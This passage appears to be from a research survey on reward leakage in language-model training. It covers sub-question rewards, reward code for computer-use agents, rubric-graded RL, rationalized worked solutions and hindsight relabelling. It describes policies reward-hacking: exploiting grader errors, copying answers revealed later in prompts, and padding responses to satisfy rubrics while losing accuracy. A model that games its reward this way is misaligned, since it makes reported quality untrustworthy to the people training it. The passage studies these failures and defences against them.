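| B | 1,1,0,1 | 1,1,0,0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| C | 1,1,0,0 | 1,1,0,0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
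| D | 1,0,0,0 | 1,0,0,0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Rollout C would earn nothing from the final answer alone, but it gets a positive advantage on question 2 because it did better there than rollout D. The rule may penalize rollout B unfairly. If B guessed 22, the penalty on question 4 is deserved, but it may instead have miscounted the overlap and then correctly added 16 and 6 to get 22. Without the rule, B's final answer would have had an advantage of +1.

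The method raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 30.9% with GRPO to 35.0% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 36.4% to 38.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Since these tests present the original problems without sub-questions, the improvement carried over to problems without help. Jiang and colleagues also compared ways of assigning credit on five of the benchmarks, using the smaller model:

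| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original problems only, with GRPO | 40.3% |
| Sub-questions shown, only the final answer rewarded | 43.9% |
| Every correct sub-answer rewarded | 41.9% |
| Only an unbroken run rewarded | 44.2% |

Rewarding every correct sub-answer was worse than rewarding none, so if sub-answers earn credit, the rule for awarding it clearly matters. But most of the improvement came from showing the questions. The full method scored 0.3 points higher than the version that rewarded only the final answer, which is too little to show that rewarding sub-answers helped.

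The questions can also be easier than they look, because later sub-questions can reveal the answers to earlier ones. One problem in the paper asks in how many directions a ball can leave a corner of an equilateral triangle so that it first returns to a corner after exactly 2009 bounces. Sub-question 1 asks for a formula for the number of bounces on the way to a point described by a and b. Sub-question 2 states the formula, 2(a + b) − 3, and then asks how many pairs have a + b = 1006. Sub-question 3 contains the phrase "For how many of the 1007 pairs", which answers sub-question 2. The policy can therefore copy its first two answers from further down the prompt. The unbroken-run rule doesn't prevent this, because the copied answers are correct.

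The trained model gives the right formula for sub-question 1, but it explains that each step in the lattice corresponds to a bounce, which does not account for the factor of 2. Deriving the formula might have lost it the reward. Sub-question 1 places the end point at the rectangular coordinates (5a, 5√3b/2), for which the number of bounces is 2a + b − 3. For example, with a = 2 and b = 2, the ball bounces three times, but the formula in sub-question 2 gives five. That formula is correct if a and b count steps along two sides of the triangles. If the checker marks answers against that formula, a policy that works from the coordinates as written gets sub-question 1 wrong and, under the rule, also loses credit for the other three.

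One example does not show how common these faults are, and the four rollouts on the original problem limit the damage. However, the instructions to the writer make the leak likely. They require each question to build on earlier ones but also be self-contained, and the simplest way to do both is to restate an earlier result. If the policy saw each question only after answering the previous one, it could not copy answers from later questions.

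### Reward code and the information barrier

Tasks for an agent that operates a computer often result in a changed file or setting, which only a program can check reliably. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated 32,112 such tasks in *CUA-GYM*, with reward code for each. Each task also needs one script that puts the computer in its starting state and another, called the golden patch, that produces the finished state.

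Wang and colleagues found that when the same agent prepared the finished state and wrote the reward code, the code tended to check how that state had been constructed instead of whether the task was complete. Suppose the task is to add a total to a budget spreadsheet, and the golden patch writes the number 4310 into cell B12. Reward code based on that patch might look for a typed 4310 there, so an agent that types the number would pass, but one that enters a formula to sum the column would fail.

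They therefore divided the work between two agents with an information barrier between them. The Generator writes the scripts and runs them on two virtual machines. The Discriminator writes the reward code in a separate process, where it can read the task and inspect both machines but cannot open the scripts or the Generator's working folder. A third agent runs the reward code on both machines and has the other two revise their work until the code distinguishes the starting state from the finished one, which rules out code that passes everything.

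The barrier hides the script but not its result, so in the spreadsheet example the Discriminator can still see 4310 in cell B12 and write the same faulty check. Code can also separate two states without measuring the task, because it can use any difference between them, such as when the file was last saved. Later filters address some of these problems. The pipeline combines several language-model judgments in a vote on each task, which covers the risk of hacking among other things, and a stronger model attempts the task to confirm that reward corresponds to success. The pipeline also scans for forbidden code patterns. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier and the scan do not eliminate hacking, since reward code can still be too loose or check something that merely tends to accompany success.

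Training on these tasks raised success rates on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, from 54.5% to 62.1% for a 35-billion-parameter model and from 62.2% to 72.6% for a 397-billion-parameter model. The two models also improved on websites outside the training set, by 3.7 and 2.0 points respectively.

Wang and colleagues treat their stable training curves as evidence that the barrier works, because exploitable rewards often make training oscillate or collapse. The benchmark scores rose along with the training reward, which is good evidence that the reward code is mostly sound. But they did not report a run without the barrier, so we can't tell how much of this is due to the barrier and how much to the filters.

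### When rubric scores and quality diverge

Rubrics are mainly for questions without a single correct answer, such as requests for medical advice. A grading model checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub, which generates its criteria from reference responses. They then had three stronger models from different companies grade the same responses.

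To measure how far the policy exploited grader errors, the paper takes the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculates the share that all three stronger models rejected. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The graders made three kinds of error in roughly equal numbers: crediting a multi-part criterion when the response met only part of it, crediting a claim that the response only implied, and accepting something on the same topic in place of the specific point.

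A better grader did not solve the whole problem. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three strong models to compare responses from the trained and original models. The three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

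A possible explanation is that criteria rewarding the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those penalizing errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. During training, the responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and met many more of the presence criteria, but they also contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the weighting and these changes as a correlation, since they did not train on rubrics with different weights.

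The rubric-free judges were instructed to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response, which probably accounts for part of the 78.4%. Their preference for the original model was also weaker on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, where they chose it on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner under both methods. The trained model's score on HealthBench's own rubrics, which physicians wrote, rose from 0.21 to 0.32. The drop in factual correctness is therefore a stronger sign of harm than the overall preference.

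### Did access to the answer cause the failures?

Both problems can occur even if the rubric writer has not seen a reference response. A grader can misread a criterion no matter who wrote it, and a writer who works from the question alone can leave out something important. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such an omission. A rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the response names Paris, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

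Rubrics that aren't based on a reference also favor presence criteria, which carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench. A reference response may make the imbalance worse, because it shows the rubric writer what a good answer contains but not the many ways an answer can go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

Seeing the answer could also contribute to grading errors. Nearly half of the weight in the medical rubrics went to specific assertions, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A grader that has just read this fact in the criterion may be more likely to read it into a vague sentence than a grader that must first state what the sentence claims. In about 18% of the grading errors, the grader credited a claim that it had inferred from context. This is consistent with the explanation, but a grader could make the same inference for other reasons.

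A model's score can depend heavily on whether it sees the criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the untrained model's prompt, its average score on the medical questions rose from 0.25 to 0.75, well above anything training achieved without the rubric. Some of the difference must come from useful reminders about what to cover. The rest could come from requirements that nobody could guess from the question, such as a particular phrase.

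A direct test would be to have the same writer produce two rubrics for each question, one with the reference response in view and one without, and then train a policy on each set with the same grader. If the reference causes additional harm, independent judges should rate the policy trained on the reference-based rubrics lower. Good responses that differ from the reference should also score lower under those rubrics.

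### Changing which criteria count

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. Their method, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. It scores all rollouts on the same prompt against the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. This is meant to keep a policy from relying on a shortcut that satisfies one criterion, since that criterion often doesn't count.

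Let w_k be the weight of criterion k and δ_k the difference between a response's mark on it and the group average. The response's lead over its group is the sum of w_k δ_k. If the trainers drop each criterion with probability f, the expected lead shrinks by the factor 1 − f, and the variance of the lead is

f(1 − f) × Σ w_k² δ_k²

Suppose each δ_k is 1, and one response leads by 4 points because of a single criterion with weight 4, while another leads by the same amount because of four criteria with weight 1 each. At f = 0.5, the variance is 4 for the first response and 1 for the second, so dropout makes the first response's reward much noisier. But GRPO's division by σ largely cancels the factor 1 − f, so a bad criterion still pushes the policy in the same direction on average. If the "ligament laxity" criterion rewards the exact phrase, it still does so whenever it is counted.

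Yang, Guo and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, scored them on other benchmarks. When training used all of the grading criteria, the score Claude gave on the harder part of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, Claude's scores were 28.2% with all of the criteria and 30.1% when training dropped half of them. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the corresponding scores were 50.4% and 57.4%.

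The peak scores were much closer, so the main benefit of dropout is a smaller decline afterwards. On ResearchQA, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Stopping training near the peak would have avoided most of the loss in either case, though trainers need an independent judge to identify the peak.

The smaller gains may be noise, because nearly every setting had only one run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions with half of the criteria dropped, which averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another with the same settings. The run without dropout averaged 23.2%. The 3-point gain in the main results comes from the 26.2% run, and the other run would have shown no gain. The 7-point difference on ResearchQA is larger than the gap between those two runs.

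Dropout also works less well when several criteria test nearly the same thing. If two of them are paraphrases and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, which raises this to 50%. It scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model size and subject, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter runs.

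### Attacking a rubric before training

RubricArmor, the method of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, looks for missing criteria before the policy can exploit them. It starts with a rubric that a model has written from the question alone and then repeats the following steps:

1. An attacker writes a response that should pass every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. The grader marks the response. If it gets full marks, a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and makes the response substantially worse.
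3. A repair agent revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The grader marks the response again. The system keeps the revision if the response now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact.

For the question about France, the attacker's response places Paris in Asia, and the repair adds a criterion about the other facts in the response. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

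Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to choose the better of two responses. RubricArmor chose correctly 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the unrevised rubrics and 74.0% for the best earlier method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing a response. A repair based on an imagined defect can penalize good answers, whereas an actual response gives the grader something to check.

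Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all of those that controlled for length or style. On one such measure, a 7-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 33.6%, up from 30.2% with the unrevised rubrics. Rubric hacking often makes responses longer and more heavily formatted, so these results are some evidence that the repairs reduced it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this evidence indirect. Unlike in the Rubric Dropout experiments, they did not track rubric scores against independent judgments during training.

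A rubric based on a reference solution can also fail good responses, and RubricArmor would not find these because its attacks search only for bad responses that pass. On the counting problem, it could discover that a rubric accepts 17 + 10 − 5 = 22, but not that the rubric rejects 16 + 6 = 22. Finding the second fault would require a solver that writes correct solutions by other methods. A repair step could then remove or loosen the criteria those solutions fail.

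## Worked solutions written toward a known answer

Many problem collections list final answers but no worked solutions. Trainers can have a model write solutions for the policy to imitate. When the model can't solve a problem, they can put the gold answer in its prompt and ask for reasoning that reaches it, a practice called rationalization. Training then teaches the policy to reproduce the solution token by token, including anything the model wrote only because it had the answer, so the leak doesn't depend on a flawed check.

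### The origin of the method

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used rationalization to extend a simpler kind of self-training, in which a model learns from its own correct solutions. The simpler kind stalls when the model stops solving new problems, since failed attempts contribute nothing. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts every problem.
2. For each problem it got wrong, the trainers add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again.
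3. The trainers keep every solution that ends in the correct answer, and remove the hints from the prompts.
4. They fine-tune the original model on these solutions (train it to imitate them) and start again with the result.

On the counting problem, a model that first answered 27 and was then given the answer 22 might go back and subtract the overlap. It might also write "The answer must be 22, since some numbers are in both lists," and Step 3 keeps either solution.

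With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, rationalization raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, from 68.8% to 72.5%. Accuracy on school mathematics barely changed (10.1% to 10.7%). On two-digit sums, accuracy rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, and the model learned sums of several lengths at once instead of mastering the shorter ones first. Zelikman and colleagues also list faulty solutions that reached the correct answer, including some in which the model claimed that the question implied the answer without explaining why.

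*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) continues the practice with a prompt that requires the model to "methodically reverse-engineer the logical steps" and to copy out the given solution before writing the thoughts that supposedly led to it.

### What knowing the answer should change

Probability theory gives a standard for judging such solutions. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the reasoning z as a hidden step between the problem x and the answer y. The probability of the correct answer is then a sum over all possible reasoning:

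p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | z, x), summed over z

To raise the logarithm of this probability, trainers should make z more likely for reasoning drawn from p(z | x, y), the distribution of reasoning given both the problem and its answer. That may look like a recommendation to show the model the answer. But Bayes' rule fixes what this distribution has to be:

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) p(y | z, x) / p(y | x)

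If the reasoning determines the answer, p(y | z, x) is either 1 or 0, and the formula describes the model's unaided attempts with the wrong ones removed. Suppose a model reaches 22 by counting in 24% of its attempts, writes 22 before counting in 1%, and gets the rest wrong. Counting then makes up 96% of the correct attempts, and writing the answer first makes up 4%. With 22 in its prompt, the model might write the answer first in half of its solutions. Sampling with the hinted prompt only approximates sampling from p(z | x, y), and the bias comes from the difference between the two distributions.

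Phan and colleagues use hints only to get started. Their method, TRICE, stores one solution per problem, at first a hinted one, and replaces it whenever an unaided attempt succeeds. They also argue that STaR is biased because it neglects hard problems when rationalization fails. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TRICE scored 74.7% and STaR scored 53.5%. Sampling several unaided attempts and training on the correct ones did slightly better than TRICE, at 77.9%.

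They also trained the hinted writer, which learned to write almost exactly what the unaided model would write, mistakes included, and then give the correct answer. On the counting problem, this would look like "16 + 11 = 27, so the answer is 22." The Kullback–Leibler divergence between writing with and without the answer was about 0.61 nats (a unit like bits) over all of the reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final answer.

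### Changing only the prompt

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured what such solutions do to the model that learns from them. They had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, solve mathematics problems under two prompts. The blind prompt contained only the problem. The answer-conditioned prompt added the gold answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept the first correct solution from each prompt and used the 935 problems that had one from both. Then they fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B with identical settings, one on each set of solutions, and tested both copies without hints. The scores are averages over three training runs:

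| Test | Blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition) | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition) | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

The model scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any fine-tuning. Training on the blind solutions left that score unchanged, so nearly the whole gap comes from a drop in accuracy caused by training on solutions written toward a known answer. The loss was zero on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and about 20 points on the hardest two.

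The answer-conditioned solutions were also about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To test whether length was the cause, Lee and colleagues cut each blind solution to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart while keeping the correct answer. A model trained on the shortened solutions scored 95.0%, which rules out length as the main explanation.

### Solutions that state the answer first

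The clearest difference between the two sets is where the answer first appears. Let pos(c) be the position of the first mention of the gold answer in the reasoning of solution c, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The answer-first rate of a collection C is the share of solutions that mention the answer in the first fifth:

AFR(C) = (1/|C|) × Σ 1[pos(c) < 0.2], summed over the solutions c in C

Here |C| is the number of solutions, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rate was 26.6% for the blind solutions and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. The rate for blind solutions is above zero presumably because the model finishes some easy problems in a few lines and spends the rest of its reasoning checking.

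Lee and colleagues then divided the answer-conditioned solutions into early and late groups, based on whether they mention the answer in the first fifth, and trained a model on each group. The groups cover different problems, and those in the early group may have answers that are easy to find. To account for this, the researchers trained two more models on the blind solutions to the same problems.

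| Problems | Blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 438 with an early answer | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 |
| 497 with a late answer | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 |

Models trained on the blind solutions to either group of problems perform equally well, so the difference comes from how the answer-conditioned solutions are written. Training on the early solutions lowers the model's score by 21.2 points more than training on the late ones in this run, and by 16.9 points more on average over three runs.

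Next they deleted the line in each early solution that first states the answer, then retrained the model. The cut removed about 1.4% of a typical solution, but accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, recovering 83% of the loss. The remaining argument was therefore still useful for training, and most of the damage must come from announcing the answer first, which teaches the model to commit to a number before working it out. The 83% figure is less certain, since other runs on the uncut early solutions scored 66.0% and 71.8%.

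### Seeing the answer and arguing toward it

The answer-conditioned prompt both reveals the answer and tells the model to reach it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer in the prompt and changing the instruction. Two of their instructions, "final-check" and "out-of-band", were neutral.

| Instruction | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
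| Derive from scratch, give the answer only at the end | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| Neutral: final-check | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Neutral: out-of-band | 94.3% | 0.7 |

When the model had the same access to the answer but a neutral instruction, the loss nearly disappeared. The instruction to argue toward the answer therefore accounts for about 15 of the 16.2 points. The loss from seeing the answer alone may be slightly larger than the table shows, because the neutral versions used a different memory-saving setup in training. One blind model trained with that setup scored 96.2%, which would put the neutral versions' losses at about 2 points.

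Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between distributions. The writer samples from P(reasoning | problem, answer), but the finished model has to work from P(reasoning | problem). The equation from Phan and colleagues shows that this can't be quite right, because solutions written without seeing the answer are also samples from P(reasoning | problem, answer) once they have been filtered for correctness. The harm comes instead from prompting for a justification, which samples from a different distribution, with far more early announcements of the answer than unaided correct solutions would contain. This reading also fits the ablation better, since a neutral prompt conditions on the answer just as much.

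### Why a correctness filter cannot catch it

When a model writes a solution without seeing the answer, reaching the right answer is evidence of good reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning on the counting problem ends in 22 nine times out of ten, and unsound reasoning one time in ten. Passing the filter then multiplies the odds that the reasoning was sound by nine. With 22 in the prompt, nearly every solution ends in 22, whether or not its reasoning is sound, so passing is almost no evidence of sound reasoning. Solutions follow the answer in the prompt even when it is wrong. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) gives an example in which a model argued for a wrong answer that had been swapped into its prompt.

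Running tests on code doesn't help either. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with programming problems, showing the writer a reference program and keeping only solutions that passed every test. The model trained on these solutions solved 58.8% of the problems in MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 68.3% for the model trained on blind solutions, which were written without seeing the reference program. Early in their reasoning, 13.0% of the solutions written with the reference program contained a word-for-word fragment of it, compared with 1.3% of the blind ones.

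A filter can do better by examining the reasoning. In logic tasks, even unaided models often reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) describes self-training that fails for this reason. When the model trained only on solutions whose steps a formal system had certified, it avoided the failure and reached up to 86% accuracy. Few subjects have such a system, though, and a checker that looks for false statements wouldn't flag a correct 22 in the opening line.

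### Longer replies, fewer answers

The answer-conditioned solutions were shorter than the blind ones, but the model trained on them wrote longer replies on MATH-500, averaging 17,882 characters compared with 13,884 for the model trained on blind solutions. It gave no answer within the 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other model. On problems that both models answered, it was still 9.5 points less accurate.

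Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned from short texts whose writer knew where to stop, without ever practicing finding an unknown answer. It still tended to state an answer early. Its answer-first rate was 48.7%, compared with 36.5% for the blind version (measured against whatever final answer the model gave). Among its wrong replies the rate was 74.2%. The model may guess a number, try to justify it, and have no practiced way to stop when the derivation doesn't reach that number. Consistent with this, the model trained on early solutions gave no answer on 15.4% of problems, compared with 1.6% for the one trained on late solutions.

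The evidence for the copied habit is weaker than these rates suggest. A fifth of a longer reply covers more text, so it is more likely to include the answer. When Lee and colleagues instead counted mentions within a fixed number of characters, on problems that all the models solved, the gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

No loss appeared on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the blind version scored 37.6% and the answer-conditioned version 40.2%. On MMLU, which covers general knowledge, they scored 54.8% and 54.0%. These differences are within the noise. Lee and colleagues infer that the harm is confined to tasks that require a derivation. But these were the same models, trained on mathematics, so the result shows only that the damage did not spread to multiple-choice questions. Training on rationalized solutions to multiple-choice questions could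 still be harmful.

### Predicting the loss before training

Models differ in how readily they state an answer they have been shown. Lee and colleagues measured this as ΔAFR, the answer-first rate of solutions a model writes after seeing the answer minus the rate for those it writes without seeing it. Measuring ΔAFR requires only a sample of solutions and the gold answers, without fine-tuning or grading the reasoning.

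Across eight reasoning models, ΔAFR had a correlation of 0.96 with the later loss on MATH-500. A distilled Llama model with a ΔAFR of −0.2 points lost 1.2 points of accuracy, while Qwen3-1.7B, at +26.2, lost 29.8. For four of the models, Lee and colleagues recorded a prediction before evaluating the trained versions:

| Model | Predicted loss | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.4 | 17.6 |
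| GLM-Z1-9B | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.4 | 29.8 |

All four predictions were close but too low. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest ΔAFR, but it scored below 5% after training on either set of solutions, so its results are not a useful test of the prediction. The measure is accurate enough to help a developer decide against using a particular writer, but it would miss a solution that argues toward the answer without naming it.

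The harm also carries over to other models. Solutions from the Nemotron model lowered a Qwen3-8B student's score by 14.8 points, and those from the GLM model lowered it by 10.2. A developer who trains on downloaded solutions can therefore have the same problem without putting an answer in a prompt.

### Repairs and their limits

The simplest fix is answer-blind generation, in which the writer never sees the answer and the trainers use the answer only to filter the writer's solutions. This needs no extra components, but it produces no usable solutions for problems the writer never solves, which are the problems rationalization was meant for.

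Instructing the writer to derive the answer first kept every problem and recovered 11.9 of the 16.2 lost points. Dropping the early solutions discarded nearly half of the data and still left a loss of 8.6 points. The neutral instructions did best, but Lee and colleagues tested them on problems the writer could solve unaided. On a problem it can't solve, a writer may have no derivation and may argue backwards from the known answer regardless of the instruction.

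Lee and colleagues also tested rationalization in its original role, using answer hints only for problems where blind attempts had failed. Adding these hinted solutions to the blind ones lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 95.2% to 91.2%. The accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fell by 1.5 points. The loss per hinted solution was somewhat smaller than in the main experiment, perhaps because the models also learned something new from the added problems.

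### Experiments in which rationalized solutions help

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 79.6% before fine-tuning, 82.4% after training on solutions written with the answer known, and 89.7% after training on solutions written without seeing the answer. Someone who compared only the first two scores would conclude that rationalization works and miss the larger gain from solutions written without the answer.

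Solutions that a model writes after seeing the answer are more likely to help its training when it rarely succeeds without seeing the answer. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to imitate its own explanations of known answers, alongside GRPO, which provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 23% of problems within four attempts, compared with 2% for GRPO alone and 12% for GRPO with imitation of expert solutions. Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage over expert solutions to the model's own explanations being closer to what it would already write. In a related method that trains on pairs of better and worse solutions, writing new explanations as the model changed raised the MATH score from 54.3% to 60.4%.

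Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, offer a proof that conditioning on the answer selects better reasoning. Let s be the probability of the gold answer after a given piece of reasoning, and μ its average over unaided attempts. Under the exact distribution p(z | x, y), the average becomes

μ + Var(s)/μ

which is never lower. If half of the attempts have s = 0.9 and half have s = 0.1, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.82. But s is the same quantity that answer probes reward, and a solution that opens with "22" scores close to 1. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) extends the result to other measures of usefulness, on the condition that usefulness and the probability of the answer are not negatively correlated. Early announcements could break that condition, since they make the answer more certain and the solution worse to learn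 from.

In practice, Lin and colleagues supplement the proof with an instruction to write a monologue that reads as a "first-encounter, real-time discovery", with no hint of having seen the answer. Training often became unstable without this instruction. With it, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 40.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 35.0% for GRPO. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that the instruction matters more than access to the answer.

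Developers also write reasoning from known answers when the provider of a stronger model sells its answers but hides its reasoning. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that reconstructed reasoning trains a student model better than the visible responses alone. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a model to write reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. Students trained on the same answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 59.5% on MBPP+ with this reasoning and 52.4% with Fable's own. A student trained with another reconstruction method, which often restated the answer instead of deriving it, scored 6.6%. Each result comes from one training run, and the paper advertises a data service built on the method. During training, one student's score on a second coding test fell from 66% to 34% and then returned to 65%,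 so small differences between students mean little here.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, combine hints with a filter for shortcuts. On the hardest problems, they take a failed attempt by the teacher, find the sharpest rise in its uncertainty within the first third, go back one step and let the teacher continue with the answer in view. The opening of the solution thus remains answer-blind. They then give each step a suspicion ratio:

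R = perplexity of the step / (−log p(answer | steps so far) + 0.01)

Perplexity is higher when the teacher assigns the step's wording a lower probability. An ordinary step with a perplexity of 3, after which the answer has a probability of 1/4, has a ratio of about 2. A sudden "so it must be 22" with a perplexity of 20 that raises the answer's probability to 0.99 has a ratio of about 1,000. The filter ignores the last two steps, where a solution should state its answer, and removes the 20% of solutions with the highest peak ratios.

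A 14-billion-parameter student trained on the filtered solutions scored 54.0% on AIME 2024. It scored 42.1% without the filter, and 34.2% when the teacher made the same number of attempts without seeing the answer. Part of the gain came from training on unaided solutions first, since mixing all the solutions together gave 43.3%. A GPT-5.4 judge found invalid reasoning or shortcuts in 8 of 30 repaired solutions before filtering and 3 of 30 afterwards. It also judged 13 of 30 rejected solutions acceptable. The filter can reject good solutions because a real insight can be as surprising, and settle the answer as suddenly, as a number copied from the prompt.

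## Relabelling attempts after the outcome is known

Trainers can also reuse a failed attempt without rewriting it. On the counting problem, a rollout that adds 16 and 11 and answers 27 is wrong, but it would be right if the question were how many entries the two lists contain in total. Hindsight relabelling keeps the attempt, replaces the task with one that the attempt happened to complete, and trains on the pair as a success. The attempt's outcome takes the place of a gold answer, and it wasn't available to the policy when it acted.

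### Hindsight experience replay

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for simulated robots. It gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary algorithm learns only that the shot failed, although the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

The method needs a policy that takes the goal as part of its input, and a rule that gives the goal achieved in any state (for a puck, its position). Training then repeats these steps:

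1. The policy attempts goal A.
2. The trainers store every step of the attempt with goal A and the reward it earned, usually a failure.
3. They look up the goal B that the attempt reached at the end.
4. They store the same steps again with B in place of A and recompute the rewards, so the attempt now counts as a success.
5. The policy trains on a random mix of both kinds of record.

In one test, the task was to turn one string of n bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, with no feedback until the strings matched. A standard algorithm solved this only for strings of up to 13 bits. With relabelling, the same algorithm solved it for strings of up to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible values.

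Relabelling is legitimate here because the goal affects which actions the policy chooses but not what those actions do. A puck hit at a given angle and speed ends up in the same place whatever the player intended. But the policy might have acted differently if its goal had been B. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out that this makes relabelled attempts off-policy, so they need an algorithm that can learn from actions the current policy wouldn't have chosen. *ARCHER* (2018) treats this mismatch as a source of bias, because a relabelled record overstates how likely the policy was to take those actions in pursuit of B.

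### How luck breaks it

Suppose an agent can pursue a goal G by a gamble that works 10% of the time or by a steady route that works 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 gambles, about 100 reach G and 900 end elsewhere. Relabelling gives the label G only to the 100 that reached it. If the trainers keep only relabelled records, every stored gamble labelled G is a success, and the gamble looks as reliable as the steady route. *GCHR* (2025) states that relabelled steps have positive rewards "by construction".

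Hindsight experience replay also keeps the records with the original goals, which include failures. How much this helps depends on what the agent was aiming for:

| Attempts | Successes labelled G | Failures labelled G | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 gambles, relabelled records only | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 1,000 gambles, all aimed at G | 200 | 900 | 18% |
| 1,000 gambles, 10 aimed at G | 101 | 9 | 92% |
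| 1,000 steady attempts, all aimed at G | 1,200 | 400 | 75% |

An attempt that aims at G and reaches it counts twice, under its original goal and under the identical new label. In the third row, 990 gambles had other goals, so the records omit their failures to reach G but include their accidental successes. This makes the gamble look better than the steady route.

Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove a general version of this in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*. They add an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Hindsight experience replay overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and in their experiments the agent learned to choose it every time. They also prove that hindsight replay is unbiased if the environment is deterministic and every goal is reachable from every starting state. In a deterministic environment, an action that reached G once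 will reach it again from the same state, which helps explain why hindsight replay works well in robot simulations.

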